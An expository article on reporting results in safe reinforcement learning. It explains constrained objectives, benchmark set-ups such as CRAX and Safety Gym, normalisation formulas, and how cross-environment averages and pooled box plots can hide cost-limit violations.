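# Reporting reward and cost distributions per environment in safe reinforcement learning

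## What a safe reinforcement learning experiment produces

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions, usually a neural network, and training changes the policy so that the agent collects more reward. The environment is the simulated task, with its own dynamics and scoring rules. An episode is one attempt at the task, from start to reset, and its return is the sum of its rewards.

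In safe reinforcement learning, the agent receives a cost as well as a reward at each step. The cost counts or measures unsafe events such as collisions. The aim is a policy with a high return whose episodic cost, the sum of the costs in one episode, stays under a limit. Researchers train each algorithm many times in many environments, then often summarize all the results with one average or one box plot per algorithm. How much information this loses depends on which results the summary combines.

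### The constrained problem

The standard formulation is the constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in a 1999 book of that name. In a Markov decision process the next state depends only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost function and a cost limit, d. Write G for the return of an episode and C for its episodic cost. The problem is then:

maximise E[G] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

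Here E is the expected value, the average over all episodes a policy could produce. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) used this version for Safety Gym, an early benchmark from OpenAI. New algorithms still start from the same framework, as *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) does. Many papers discount the sums, so later steps count for less. A policy can meet a discounted limit but exceed an undiscounted one, so it matters which one a paper reports.

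Most benchmarks limit the mean cost per episode, so a policy with a cost of 0 in nine out of ten episodes and 250 in the tenth exactly meets a limit of 25. Stricter constraints exist, such as a limit on the mean cost of the worst episodes (the conditional value at risk).

### Why cost stays apart from reward

Subtracting cost from reward with a fixed weight would combine them into one number, but it can favor unsafe behavior. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the post that announced the benchmark, gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If trips pay well enough, reckless driving is the best policy. Under a constraint, the designer instead picks an acceptable collision rate, and the algorithm adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

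Ray and colleagues point out that no formula converts a safety requirement into the right penalty, and that too large a penalty may stop the agent from learning anything. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, measured how hard it is to find the right penalty by trial. They trained agents to reach a goal under up to three behavioural requirements, such as staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time, and tried seven penalty sizes for each requirement. With one requirement, every penalty size produced a compliant agent, and many of these agents also did well at the task. With two requirements, only 2 of the 49 combinations produced an agent that both complied and did well at the task. With three, none of the 343 did. A finer grid might have found more, so the experiment shows that the search takes a lot of computation,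 but leaves open whether a good combination exists for three requirements.

For some problems, though, no fixed penalty is enough. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as it can in a connecting area. It can stay in a region or return to the connecting area, but it cannot stay in the connecting area. Choosing at random between the two available moves solves the problem, with a third of the time in each place. Fixed rewards for time spent in each place cannot replace the requirements. If the three rewards differ, some other policy always scores higher than the right one. If they are equal, every policy scores the same, so maximising the sum gives no reason to choose the right one. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022)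 similarly shows that when every optimal policy of a constrained problem depends on the past, no reward based only on the current situation has the same optimal policy. Neither result guarantees that a constrained algorithm will succeed, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show that standard methods which adjust the penalty during training can also fail on their example.

More return is always better, but Ray and colleagues argue that reducing cost below the limit d no longer makes the system usefully safer. They therefore rank any policy that breaks the limit below every policy that keeps it, however high its return. A single score that adds return and cost together cannot represent this rule.

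One objection to this approach is that somebody still has to write the cost function, and an error in it makes the agent unsafe just as an error in the reward would. Ray and colleagues reply that researchers can learn cost functions from human data, as they already do with rewards. A low reported cost shows only that the agent avoided the events the cost function measures, not whether it caused other harms.

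### The set-up of CRAX

Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a benchmark paper from June 2026, ran an experiment that has all the parts in view. CRAX simulates robots on graphics processors, which makes repeated training much cheaper than on older suites. Its navigation and velocity tasks descend from the suite of Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, who analysed 16 algorithms across 54 environments. CRAX has eight tasks:

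| Task | What earns reward | What incurs cost | Steps per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | Reaching a series of goals | Entering or hitting hazards | 1,000 |
| Point Circle | Circling at a set radius | Leaving the permitted area; hazards at higher levels | 1,000 |
| Point Push | Pushing a block into a goal | Entering or hitting hazards | 2,000 |
| Humanoid Velocity | Moving forward | Exceeding a speed limit | 2,000 |
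| Humanoid Height | Moving forward | Rising above a height limit | 1,000 |
| Spider Lift | Walking forward | Touching the floor with a restricted foot | 500 |
| Walker Pathway | Walking forward | Stepping into hazard zones; falling | 2,000 |
| Reacher Reach | Bringing a robot arm to a target | Passing any part of the arm over a hazard | 200 |

Each task comes at three difficulty levels. In Spider Lift, the number of feet the six-legged robot must keep off the floor rises from two to four. In Humanoid Velocity, the speed limit is half as high at Level 3 as at Level 1. Changing the level changes the layout or the cost function, so each task at each level is a separate environment, for a total of 24.

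The cost limit is 25 per episode in all of these environments, but it is stricter in some than in others. If every unsafe step cost one unit, the limit would allow one unsafe step in eight in Reacher Reach and one in eighty in Humanoid Velocity. The units also differ. In Humanoid Velocity, each step above the speed limit adds a fixed cost, while in Humanoid Height, the cost increases as the robot rises higher.

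Tomilin and colleagues compare seven safe reinforcement learning algorithms with one that ignores cost. Five algorithms, four of them in CRAX, come up repeatedly in this literature:

- PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the unconstrained reference. It raises the return in small steps by clipping the ratio between the new and old probabilities of each action, so that one update gains nothing from a large change.
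- PPO-Lagrangian runs PPO on reward minus λ times cost. After each round of training it sets λ to max(0, λ + η(Ĉ − d)), where Ĉ is the latest mean episodic cost and η a step size, so the price of cost rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.
- CPO comes from Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*. Each update looks for the largest gain in reward within a small region around the current policy, subject to an estimate of the cost staying within the limit. CRAX leaves it out, but Safety Gym includes it.
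- P3O comes from Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, and replaces the constraint with a penalty term in PPO's clipped objective. The CRAX version raises the penalty coefficient when the policy breaks the limit.
- FOCOPS comes from Zhang, Vuong and Ross (2020), in *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space*. It works out the best constraint-satisfying update as if any policy were available, then fits the neural network to that policy with ordinary gradient steps.

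The other four algorithms in CRAX are variants on these ideas. PPOPID adjusts λ with a type of controller used in engineering, PPOSauté shows the agent how much of its cost budget remains, and CRPO alternates between steps that raise reward and steps that cut cost. PPOCost subtracts cost from reward at a fixed weight of one and does not use the cost limit, so strictly only six of the seven are constrained algorithms.

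Belouadah and colleagues note that when a method adjusts λ during training, λ reacts late and the cost swings above and below the limit. Whether the final policy exceeds the limit may then depend on when in a swing training stops.

### The table of results

One complete training of an algorithm in one environment, from one random seed, is a run. Tomilin and colleagues made ten runs for each algorithm in each environment, with 500 million steps of training per run. By the account in their main text, they then tried out each final policy in 128 evaluation episodes. (An appendix states instead that the reported figures come from episodes logged during training. The counts below follow the main text.)

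The raw results fill a table with five axes:

| Axis | What changes along it | Number in CRAX at Level 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | The training method | 8 |
| Environment | The task, with its reward and cost functions | 8 |
| Cost limit | The value of d | 1 (d = 25) |
| Run | The random seed | 10 |
| Episode | Chance events in one attempt, with the policy fixed | 128 |

Level 1 alone has 8 × 8 × 10 = 640 runs and 640 × 128 = 81,920 evaluation episodes. Each episode has a return and a cost, so Level 1 produces 163,840 numbers. All three levels together produce three times as many. The main experiment uses a single cost limit, but a side experiment with PPO-Lagrangian adds limits of 15 and 35.

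The published tables are much smaller. The most detailed one gives the mean reward and mean cost for each algorithm in each environment, a total of 128 numbers at Level 1. Each mean is taken over 1,280 episodes from ten policies. A shorter table has only 16 numbers at Level 1. For each algorithm at each level, it gives the number of environments in which the algorithm had the highest reward among the safe algorithms, and the percentage of environments in which it was safe.

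Here, an algorithm counts as "safe" in an environment if its mean cost, averaged over runs, is below 25. If nine runs have a mean cost of 20 each and a tenth has a mean cost of 60, the average is 24 and the algorithm counts as safe, although one of its ten policies has a mean cost of more than twice the limit. The word "violation" is ambiguous in the same way, because it can mean that a single episode, a run's mean, or the average over runs exceeds the limit.

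### Four kinds of spread

A "distribution of costs" can be taken along any of several axes of this table. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) separates variation between repeated trials of one fixed policy from variation between training runs. It also measures variation over time within a run, which concerns the course of training more than the final policy. An experiment with several environments and several limits adds variation between environments and between limits.

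Even with a fixed policy, results vary across episodes because hazards and targets may appear in new places and the policy may choose actions at random. Anyone deploying a particular trained policy needs to know this spread, because it describes what the policy may do next time. It is also the only spread the constraint refers to, since E[C] is the mean over the episodes of one policy in one environment.

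Results vary across runs because training involves chance. Two runs with identical settings but different seeds can produce quite different policies, so a researcher can use the spread across runs to judge what to expect from training again. Charts usually show each run as a single number, its mean over episodes.

Spread over environments is different because the environments were chosen, not drawn at random. CRAX uses eight tasks and three levels, and a different choice would have given a different spread. Spread over limits also depends on which limits are chosen. An algorithm trained at limits of 15, 25 and 35 has solved three different problems, so we would expect its cost to differ between them. A high percentile over environments or limits therefore mostly identifies which environment or limit was hard, whereas a high percentile over episodes estimates how bad results get by chance.

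The same data can look very different depending on which axis of variation a chart shows. Suppose that the episodic costs of each policy have a standard deviation of 30, and that the true mean costs of the ten policies have a standard deviation of 4. A chart of all 1,280 episodes includes both sources of variation, and since variances add, its standard deviation is √(30² + 4²), or about 30. A chart of the ten run means has a standard deviation of √(30²/128 + 4²), or about 5, because averaging each policy's 128 episodes removes nearly all of the variation between them. The policies look erratic in the first chart and consistent in the second, though both charts are accurate. Readers can tell which kind of variation they are seeing only if the caption states what each point is and what varies between the points.

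The error bars in CRAX's main chart are 95% confidence intervals over the ten seeds, so they measure how precisely the experiment estimates the mean. They shrink as the number of runs grows, but the spread of the runs does not. Chan and colleagues therefore reject confidence intervals as a measure of variability and use the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles) instead.

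Nobody can read 163,840 numbers, so every paper has to collapse some axes. Averaging over episodes is the easiest to justify because the constraint uses that mean, although it hides how bad the worst episodes are. The definition of the problem doesn't justify averaging over runs, environments or limits. Chan and colleagues recommend looking at each environment separately as well as combining them. To combine them, they rank the algorithms within each environment and average the ranks, which avoids mixing different reward scales but discards the size of the differences. Each axis other than episodes therefore needs a decision about whether a summary may collapse it, based in part on what information readers would lose.

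## Averages of normalised reward and cost across environments

A plain average of returns from several environments mostly reflects the environment with the largest numbers. *Reward-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists optimal-policy scores for common simulated tasks, including 800 for a balancing task and 10,574 for HalfCheetah, a running task. A gain of 8% of the optimal score on HalfCheetah would raise the raw average more than learning the balancing task from scratch. Returns can also differ in sign. In MountainCar, the agent receives −1 at every step until it reaches the goal, and *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models* (2026) treats an average return of −110 as success.

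Costs have the same problem, even when every environment has the same limit. In the results of Ji and colleagues, unconstrained PPO has a mean episodic cost of 1.3 times the limit in DoggoPush1, where a four-legged robot pushes a box, and 33 times the limit in DoggoCircle1, where it runs in circles. An average of raw costs would depend almost entirely on environments with high costs, like DoggoCircle1.

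Researchers therefore divide each score by a reference value before they average. The choice of reference also decides how much each environment counts.

### The formulas in use

Safety Gym's 18 constrained environments combine three robots (Point, Car and the four-legged Doggo), three tasks (reaching goals, pressing buttons and pushing a box) and two densities of hazards. Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms in each environment, with three runs per algorithm and a cost limit of 25. The algorithms were PPO, PPO-Lagrangian, CPO, TRPO (an unconstrained predecessor of PPO) and TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds the adjustable penalty to TRPO.

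For each run, Ray and colleagues recorded the mean return and mean episodic cost at the end of training, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over all of training divided by the number of steps. The cost rate measures how much unsafe behaviour occurred during training. Episodes last 1,000 steps, so a cost rate of 0.025 means that training episodes had an average cost of 25, which is exactly the limit. They concede that a run whose cost swings widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

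Their rule ranks an agent that keeps within the cost limit above one that breaks it, regardless of return, but it doesn't rank two agents that both keep within the limit in the same environment. After equal amounts of training, one such agent dominates the other if it is at least as good on both return and cost rate and strictly better on one of them. If one has the higher return and the other the lower cost rate, neither dominates.

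To compare algorithms across environments, they normalise each run and then average over environments and seeds. Write R for a run's mean return, C for its mean episodic cost and ρ for its cost rate, with the subscript PPO for the final values of unconstrained PPO in the same environment. Then:

normalised return = R / R_PPO

normalised violation = max(0, C − d) / max(ε, C_PPO − d), with ε = 10⁻⁶

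normalised cost rate = ρ / ρ_PPO

PPO scores 1 on all three by construction. A normalised violation of 0 means the run met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO, which ignores cost. Algorithms are then compared by a rule like the one for agents. The average violation should be zero or within noise of zero. Among algorithms that pass, one dominates another if it has both a higher average return and a lower average cost rate.

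A different pair of formulas comes from offline safe reinforcement learning, where the algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and never tries an action itself. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a benchmark known as DSRL. For each task they take the lowest and highest returns observed, r_min and r_max, and compute:

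normalised reward = (R − r_min) / (r_max − r_min)

normalised cost = (C + ε) / (d + ε)

Here ε is a small positive number that prevents division by zero when the limit is zero. Their definition multiplies the reward by 100, but their tables use the scale from 0 to 1. A normalised cost below 1 counts as safe. Each figure in their main table is an average over three cost limits, three seeds and 20 evaluation episodes.

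Ji and colleagues mix the two approaches, using PPO's return as the reference for reward and the limit as the reference for cost. When they compare their implementations with older ones, they reduce ten environments to a single number, the average normalised reward divided by the average normalised cost. This ratio can contradict the ranking rule in Safety Gym. Suppose one algorithm has a reward of 0.6 at a cost of 0.9, and another has a reward of 0.3 at a cost of 0.3. Both are safe and the first has twice the reward, but its ratio is 0.67, while the second's is 1.0. A third algorithm with a reward of 0.9 and a cost of 1.2 is unsafe, but its ratio of 0.75 is also higher than the first's.

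In *GUARD*, a benchmark with eight types of robot, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2023) normalise reward and cost against TRPO's and cap the normalised reward at 1. When normalised rewards are negative, they shift all the values in the experiment up by an amount that depends on the lowest. Adding a worse algorithm to the comparison can therefore change the other algorithms' scores. They set the cost limit to zero, so a normalised cost of 0.1, a tenth of TRPO's cost, still violates it.

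| Benchmark | Normalised reward | Normalised cost | Score of a policy exactly at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | Return ÷ PPO's return | Excess over the limit ÷ PPO's excess | 0 |
| DSRL | Position between the task's lowest and highest returns | Cost ÷ limit | 1 |
| Safety-Gymnasium | Return ÷ PPO's return | Cost ÷ limit | 1 |
| GUARD | Return ÷ TRPO's return, at most 1 | Cost ÷ TRPO's cost | 0, as the limit is zero |

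The DSRL formulas appear to have become the convention in offline work. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Su, Peng and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) both use them with three limits and three seeds. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) refers to the "standard DSRL evaluation protocol" but tests one limit per task instead of three.

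Differences in cost limits affect comparisons between papers, because the same behaviour has a higher normalised cost under a stricter limit. Behaviour cloning imitates the recorded episodes and ignores the limit. For CarButton1, where the Car robot presses buttons, Liu and colleagues report a normalised cost of 1.38 for behaviour cloning, while Keswani and colleagues, who set the limit at 10, report 6.19. The different limits probably account for most of this gap.

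Other recent papers do not normalise. Tomilin and colleagues report raw means for CRAX, and *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) tabulates and plots raw averages by environment. Raw costs can be hard to plot. That paper's plots share one scale, and one algorithm's cost is too large to show clearly on it.

### Safety Gym's averages by robot

Ray and colleagues also published their averages for subsets of the 18 environments, so it is possible to see what went into the overall figures. Each robot has six environments, and the overall average is the mean of the three robot averages:

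| Algorithm | Measure | Point | Car | Doggo | All 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | Return | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.000 | 0.240 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | Violation | 0.054 | 0.004 | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Return | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 | 0.331 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | Violation | 0.014 | 0.022 | 0.019 | 0.018 |
| CPO | Return | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 | 0.784 |
| CPO | Violation | 0.353 | 0.361 | 1.065 | 0.593 |

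PPO-Lagrangian keeps more than a third of PPO's return with Point and with Car, but none of it with Doggo. Its average of 0.24, or about a quarter of PPO's return, doesn't match the result for any of the three robots. Someone with a wheeled robot would underestimate the algorithm from this average, and someone with a legged robot would not learn that it fails to do the task.

CPO's average violation of 0.593 is misleading in the other direction. CPO removes nearly two thirds of PPO's excess cost with Point and Car, but with Doggo its violation is 1.065, so it exceeded the limit by slightly more than PPO did, even though CPO is designed to respect the limit and PPO ignores cost. A reader who saw only the average would think that CPO was partly successful everywhere, removing about 40% of the excess cost.

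The difference between the two Lagrangian methods also varies by robot. TRPO-Lagrangian's average return is 0.091 higher, but about 80% of that difference comes from the Point environments. With Car the two methods are level, and with Doggo both have returns close to zero.

An average also depends on which environments go into it. Ray and colleagues recommend a smaller set of six environments, SG6, for researchers with limited computing power. It includes every robot, task and level at least once, but four of the six environments use Point and only one uses Doggo, the robot in a third of the full set. PPO-Lagrangian's average normalised return is 0.24 on the full set and 0.38 on SG6. CPO's rises from 0.784 to 1.021, so it appears to earn less than PPO on the full set but slightly more on SG6. Five of the SG6 environments are Level 1 and only one is Level 2, which probably contributes to these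 increases, since the constrained algorithms all have lower normalised returns at Level 2.

The robot averages have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because each covers three tasks at two levels. GUARD's summary charts average over all available robots for each task, so they would not reveal a failure confined to one robot, such as CPO's failure with Doggo.

### Costs that offset each other

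Dividing cost by the limit usefully puts every environment on the same scale, where 1 means the cost equals the limit. But averaging these ratios can hide a violation. Suppose two environments each have a limit of 25, and an algorithm has a mean episodic cost of 5 in one and 45 in the other. Its normalised costs are 0.2 and 1.8, which average 1.0. Keswani and colleagues count a normalised cost of up to 1 as safe, so the algorithm would pass under their rule even though it exceeds the limit by 80% in the second environment.

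Clipping each cost at the limit before averaging, as in Safety Gym, prevents this. If we measure the excess in units of the limit, the two environments score 0 and 0.8, and the average is 0.4. The two averages have a simple relationship:

average ratio − 1 = average excess − average unused allowance

The unused allowance is how far a cost falls below the limit, again in units of the limit. In the example both terms are 0.4, so they cancel. With n environments, the cost in one could reach n times the limit without pushing the average above 1, if the cost in all the others was zero.

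Whether this offsetting matters depends on what the limit is for. If each limit states what is acceptable in its environment, a robot that hits fewer obstacles than permitted in one building does not make up for hitting too many in another. Offsetting would be defensible if a single operator ran all the tasks and cared only about total harm. But that operator would want to add up harm in common units and weight each task by how often it occurs, and an average of ratios does neither.

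Offsetting is common in published results. In the comparison by Ji and colleagues, their own implementation of CPO has an average cost ratio of 0.90 over ten environments, as calculated from their table. It exceeds the limit in all four navigation tasks, with ratios from 1.10 to 1.75, but the six velocity tasks bring the average down with a mean ratio of about 0.49. When each environment's excess is clipped at zero, the average excess is 0.21, and CPO would clearly fail.

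Offline papers provide several more cases:

| Algorithm and group of tasks | Average cost ratio | Ratios above 1 include |
|---|---|---|
| B2R, 21 Safety-Gymnasium tasks | 0.73 | CarCircle1 at 2.14, CarCircle2 at 1.90 |
| TraC, the same 21 tasks | 0.92 | SwimmerVelocity at 3.21, HalfCheetahVelocity at 2.50 |
| LSPC, 8 Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks | 0.32 | CarRun at 2.06 |

The first two rows come from Su and colleagues, who developed B2R, and the third from Keswani and colleagues. LSPC is the most extreme case. In seven of its eight tasks the ratio is at most 0.29, so the average is far below the limit even though LSPC's mean cost in CarRun is twice the limit. Su and colleagues also report that B2R meets the limit in 35 of 38 tasks, and they name the three where it fails.

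An average can also make an algorithm look unsafe because of a single environment. Liu and colleagues report an average cost ratio of 1.2 on three tasks from the driving simulator MetaDrive for BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded episodes that met the cost limit. The three ratios are 0.14, 0.21 and 3.25, so BC-Safe is well under the limit in two tasks and far over it in one. Su and colleagues list the same three ratios but include six more MetaDrive tasks, each with a ratio of 0.4 or less. The average over all nine tasks is 0.58, which is within the limit even though it includes the failure at 3.25.

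Averaging reward and cost separately also hides which rewards came with which costs. In the ten-environment comparison by Ji and colleagues, about 35% of CPO's summed normalised reward comes from the four tasks where it exceeds the cost limit. Under Safety Gym's ranking rule, those returns should not count in CPO's favour against an algorithm that stayed within the limit. The average return still includes them in full, next to an average cost that appears safe.

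### What clipping leaves unsolved

The average clipped violation is zero if every run in every environment meets the limit, and positive otherwise. No other average in this section has that property. But few algorithms score exactly zero, and a small positive average is hard to interpret. For example, PPO-Lagrangian's average of 0.026 over 54 runs could mean that all 54 exceeded the limit slightly, or that 53 met it and one exceeded it by 1.4 times as much as PPO.

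Clipping also penalises ordinary noise. Costs under a Lagrangian method swing around the limit, so some runs finish a little above it and others a little below. If the limit is 25 and two runs have mean costs of 23 and 27, their average meets the limit, but their clipped excesses are 0 and 2, which average 1. This is presumably why Ray and colleagues accept averages "within noise of zero", although they do not specify how large the noise may be.

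The choice of denominator is a more serious problem. Safety Gym divides an algorithm's excess cost by PPO's excess cost, which varies between environments. If an algorithm's mean cost is 50, twice the limit of 25, its excess of 25 scores 0.5 where PPO's excess is 50 and 0.14 where PPO's excess is 175. The same violation counts three and a half times as much in the first environment. PPO ignores cost, so its excess is large where hazards are hard to avoid by accident, and the formula gives a violation less weight in those environments.

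The range can be much wider than that. If we apply the Safety Gym formula to the PPO results of Ji and colleagues, a policy at twice the limit would score 3.2 in DoggoPush1 and 0.03 in DoggoCircle1, so the same breach would count about a hundred times as much in DoggoPush1.

CPO's published average normalised violation is 0.757 over the nine Level 1 environments but only 0.428 over the nine at Level 2, although Level 2 has more hazards. The normalisation may explain this drop. Ray and colleagues observe that the costs of unconstrained agents jump at Level 2, which makes the denominator larger, so CPO's score could fall even if its actual excess stayed the same or grew. Readers cannot tell from the averages alone whether the excess fell, stayed the same or grew.

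The formula gives unusable scores where PPO already meets the limit, because the denominator is then one millionth. An excess of a single unit of cost scores a million, which adds more than 55,000 to an average over 18 environments. This problem does not seem to have arisen in Ray and colleagues' experiment, where PPO's average violation is 1.0 on every subset, as expected if it exceeded the limit in all 18 environments. Anyone who reuses the formula on other environments has to check first that PPO exceeds the limit in each of them.

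Dividing by PPO's return has similar effects on reward. In PointPush1, where the Point robot pushes a box, Ji and colleagues report a normalised return of 5.30 for RCPO, another constrained algorithm. PPO probably did poorly there, since two other constrained algorithms also score above 2. RCPO's average over the 20 navigation tasks is 0.78, but it falls to 0.55 without PointPush1, which accounts for a third of the total. GUARD's cap would count the 5.30 as 1. The cap stops one environment from dominating the average, but it also removes the difference between an algorithm that matches the reference and one that greatly exceeds it.

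The DSRL reward formula needs no reference algorithm, but the highest observed return may come from an episode that exceeded the cost limit, in which case safe policies may be unable to reach 1. Among the algorithms that Liu and colleagues found safe, the best normalised reward is 0.07 in CarButton1 and 1.0 in HalfCheetahVelocity. A reward of 0.07 may therefore be a good result in one environment and a failure in another, but an average counts it the same in both.

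### Why average at all

Ray and colleagues average across environments for practical reasons. A benchmark needs a way to determine which algorithm is better across 18 environments, and rules for comparing two agents in one environment do not provide this. Normalised values also make comparison with a reference point easy. A reader can see that CPO had about 59% of PPO's excess cost without knowing what costs are typical in each environment. Without averaging across environments, five algorithms, 18 environments and three measures would give 270 numbers, even after averaging over runs.

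Alongside the averages, they printed learning curves for each of the 18 environments, with return, episodic cost and cost rate in their original units and a dashed line at the target value for the cost measures. Their discussion notes that the constrained algorithms struggled to learn safe movement with Doggo, which the overall averages do not show. The offsets described above are visible because Ji, Liu, Su, Keswani and their colleagues all printed results for individual environments, alongside or instead of averages.

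## What box plots and other pooled charts hide

A box plot shows the median and spread of results, so it includes some of the information an average leaves out. But if a paper draws one box per algorithm for results from several environments, readers can't tell which environment produced which result. Separate boxes for reward and cost also hide which rewards came with which costs.

### How a box plot is built

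The statistician John Tukey introduced the box plot in 1970, as Wickham and Stryjewski (2012) recount in *40 years of boxplots*. Suppose an algorithm has 20 runs, with mean episodic costs of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 40. To draw the standard version of the plot:

1. Sort the values and mark the median with a line. Here it is 21, halfway between the tenth and eleventh values.
2. Draw a box from the lower quartile to the upper quartile. By Tukey's rule these are the medians of the lower and upper halves of the data, here 11 and 31.
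3. Take the length of the box, called the interquartile range (here 20), and place an invisible fence 1.5 times that distance beyond each end, at −19 and 61.
4. Draw a line, called a whisker, from each end of the box to the furthest value inside the fence. Here the whiskers end at 2 and 40.
5. Plot any value beyond the fences as a separate point. This example has none.

Software packages compute quartiles in slightly different ways. The default in the statistical language R, which Gang, Lin and Tong use in *Unifying Boxplots*, puts the ends of this box at 11.5 and 30.5.

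Box plots take up little space, and a few extreme values barely affect them. Hofmann, Kafadar and Wickham (2011) note in *Letter-value plots* that the box and the fences hold steady unless errors affect at least a quarter of the data, all in the same tail. Box plots also fit side by side, and one chart in the paper compares 135,605 internet sessions in 32 groups. A safe reinforcement learning paper could use the same layout, with one box per environment, labeled on the axis.

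### Peaks, sample size and tails

Even for a single environment, a box plot can hide the fact that costs fall into separate groups. Suppose ten runs have costs of 1 to 10 and ten have costs of 41 to 50. The median is 25.5 and the box stretches from 5.5 to 45.5. If the limit is 25, a typical run appears to finish close to it, but no run had a cost between 10 and 41. Pooling makes such gaps likely because environments differ in their typical costs, but gaps can also occur within one task. *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2023) plots the costs of 20,000 episodes of a treasure-hunting task as histograms and reports that a policy chosen for its low expected cost reached the maximum possible cost in a significant share of episodes.

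Matejka and Fitzmaurice (2017), in *Same Stats, Different Graphs*, showed that very different data can produce the same box plot. Their program repeatedly moves points in a dataset by small random amounts. It keeps a move only if the chosen statistics stay the same to two decimal places, and it favours moves that bring the points closer to a target shape. Starting from normally distributed data, they produced five more distributions with points pushed to the left, to the right, towards the edges or into separate clusters. All six have the same median, quartiles and whisker ends, so their box plots are identical. More data would not prevent this, since R Documentation's *Box plot data* lists a released version with 2,484 values in each of five distributions. They built these datasets on purpose, so the demonstration does not show how often real results that differ this much share a box plot.

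A box plot also doesn't show how many values went into it. With five runs, Tukey's rule puts the ends of the box at the second and fourth values, the median line at the third and, unless a value lies beyond a fence, the whiskers at the first and fifth. The chart then draws only the five data points, in a form that readers associate with a summary of many. Even 20 runs give imprecise quartiles. A quartile estimated from 20 independent, normally distributed values has a standard error of about 0.30 standard deviations, by a formula in Hofmann and colleagues, so a range of two standard errors either side is nearly as wide as the box.

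The best evidence on how scientists chart small samples comes from physiology. In *Beyond Bar and Line Graphs*, Weissgerber, Milic and colleagues (2015) reviewed all 703 full-length research articles that the top quarter of physiology journals published in the first three months of 2014. They mainly criticized bar graphs, which 85.6% of the articles used, while only 5.3% included a box plot. In the typical article, the smallest group in any figure had four observations. At that size they recommend plotting every value, because a box plot would be hard to interpret. Safe reinforcement learning experiments are often about as small, with three runs per environment in Safety Gym and ten in CRAX. The review counted charts and did not test whether readers drew wrong conclusions from them. It seems to have influenced practice, or at least coincided with a change, because Weissgerber, Savic and colleagues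 (2017) reported in *Data visualization, bar naked* that many journals had begun to require authors to show the distribution of their data.

For safety, the upper tail matters most, and a box plot describes it poorly. A quarter of the values lie above the box, and the whisker gives the position of only one of them. The whisker can also get shorter as a failure gets worse. If the highest of the 20 costs above rose from 40 to 70, it would cross the fence and become a separate point, and the whisker would shrink to 38. The box resists extreme values, which makes it a good summary but can also hide rising costs. If one environment supplies less than a quarter of the runs and already has the highest costs, those costs can rise without limit and the box will not move.

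The separate points would still reveal such a failure, if the paper plots them and readers take them seriously. Many charts label them outliers, which suggests flukes or errors. Gang and colleagues point out that Tukey called them only "outside" or "far out". They also show that the number of separate points grows with the sample, because about 0.7% of normally distributed values fall beyond the fences. Each algorithm in CRAX has 10,240 evaluation episodes at Level 1, so a box plot of normally distributed costs would have about 70 such points by chance.

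Pooling also changes which runs a box plot marks as outliers. Suppose five runs in an easy environment have costs of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 30, where the last run failed. In a box plot of that environment alone, the upper fence is at 8, so the failed run appears as a separate point. If we pool these runs with the 20 from the earlier example, the fence moves to 66 and the failed run falls within the whisker's range.

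### Shuffling the environment labels

A better chart could fix all the losses of information described so far, but no pooled chart can show which environment each run came from. A pooled chart depends only on the collection of values, so swapping the environment labels of any two runs would leave it unchanged. Readers therefore cannot use it to answer a question about one environment if swapping labels would change the answer.

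Take the 20 costs from 2 to 40 again, and suppose they come from four environments with five runs each and a cost limit of 25. Eight runs exceed the limit. Here are two algorithms with exactly these costs:

| Environment | A: mean cost of each run | A: average | A: runs over 25 | B: mean cost of each run | B: average | B: runs over 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 10, 18, 26, 34 | 18 | 2 | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 | 6 | 0 |
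| 2 | 4, 12, 20, 28, 36 | 20 | 2 | 12, 14, 16, 18, 20 | 16 | 0 |
| 3 | 6, 14, 22, 30, 38 | 22 | 2 | 22, 24, 26, 28, 30 | 26 | 3 |
| 4 | 8, 16, 24, 32, 40 | 24 | 2 | 32, 34, 36, 38, 40 | 36 | 5 |

The box plots are identical, but A's success depends on the seed and B's depends on the environment. Two in five of A's runs fail in every environment, but a user could train several policies, test them and keep one that meets the limit. With B, every run is safe in environments 1 and 2, but in environment 4 a user would have no safe policy to choose. If we average over runs, as CRAX does, A is safe in all four environments and B in only two.

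The variance of the costs over all 20 runs is 133 for both algorithms, but it comes from different sources. For A, 128 comes from differences between runs in the same environment and 5 from differences between the environments' averages. For B, 8 comes from differences between runs in the same environment and 125 from differences between the environments' averages. A pooled chart shows the total spread but not how much comes from each source.

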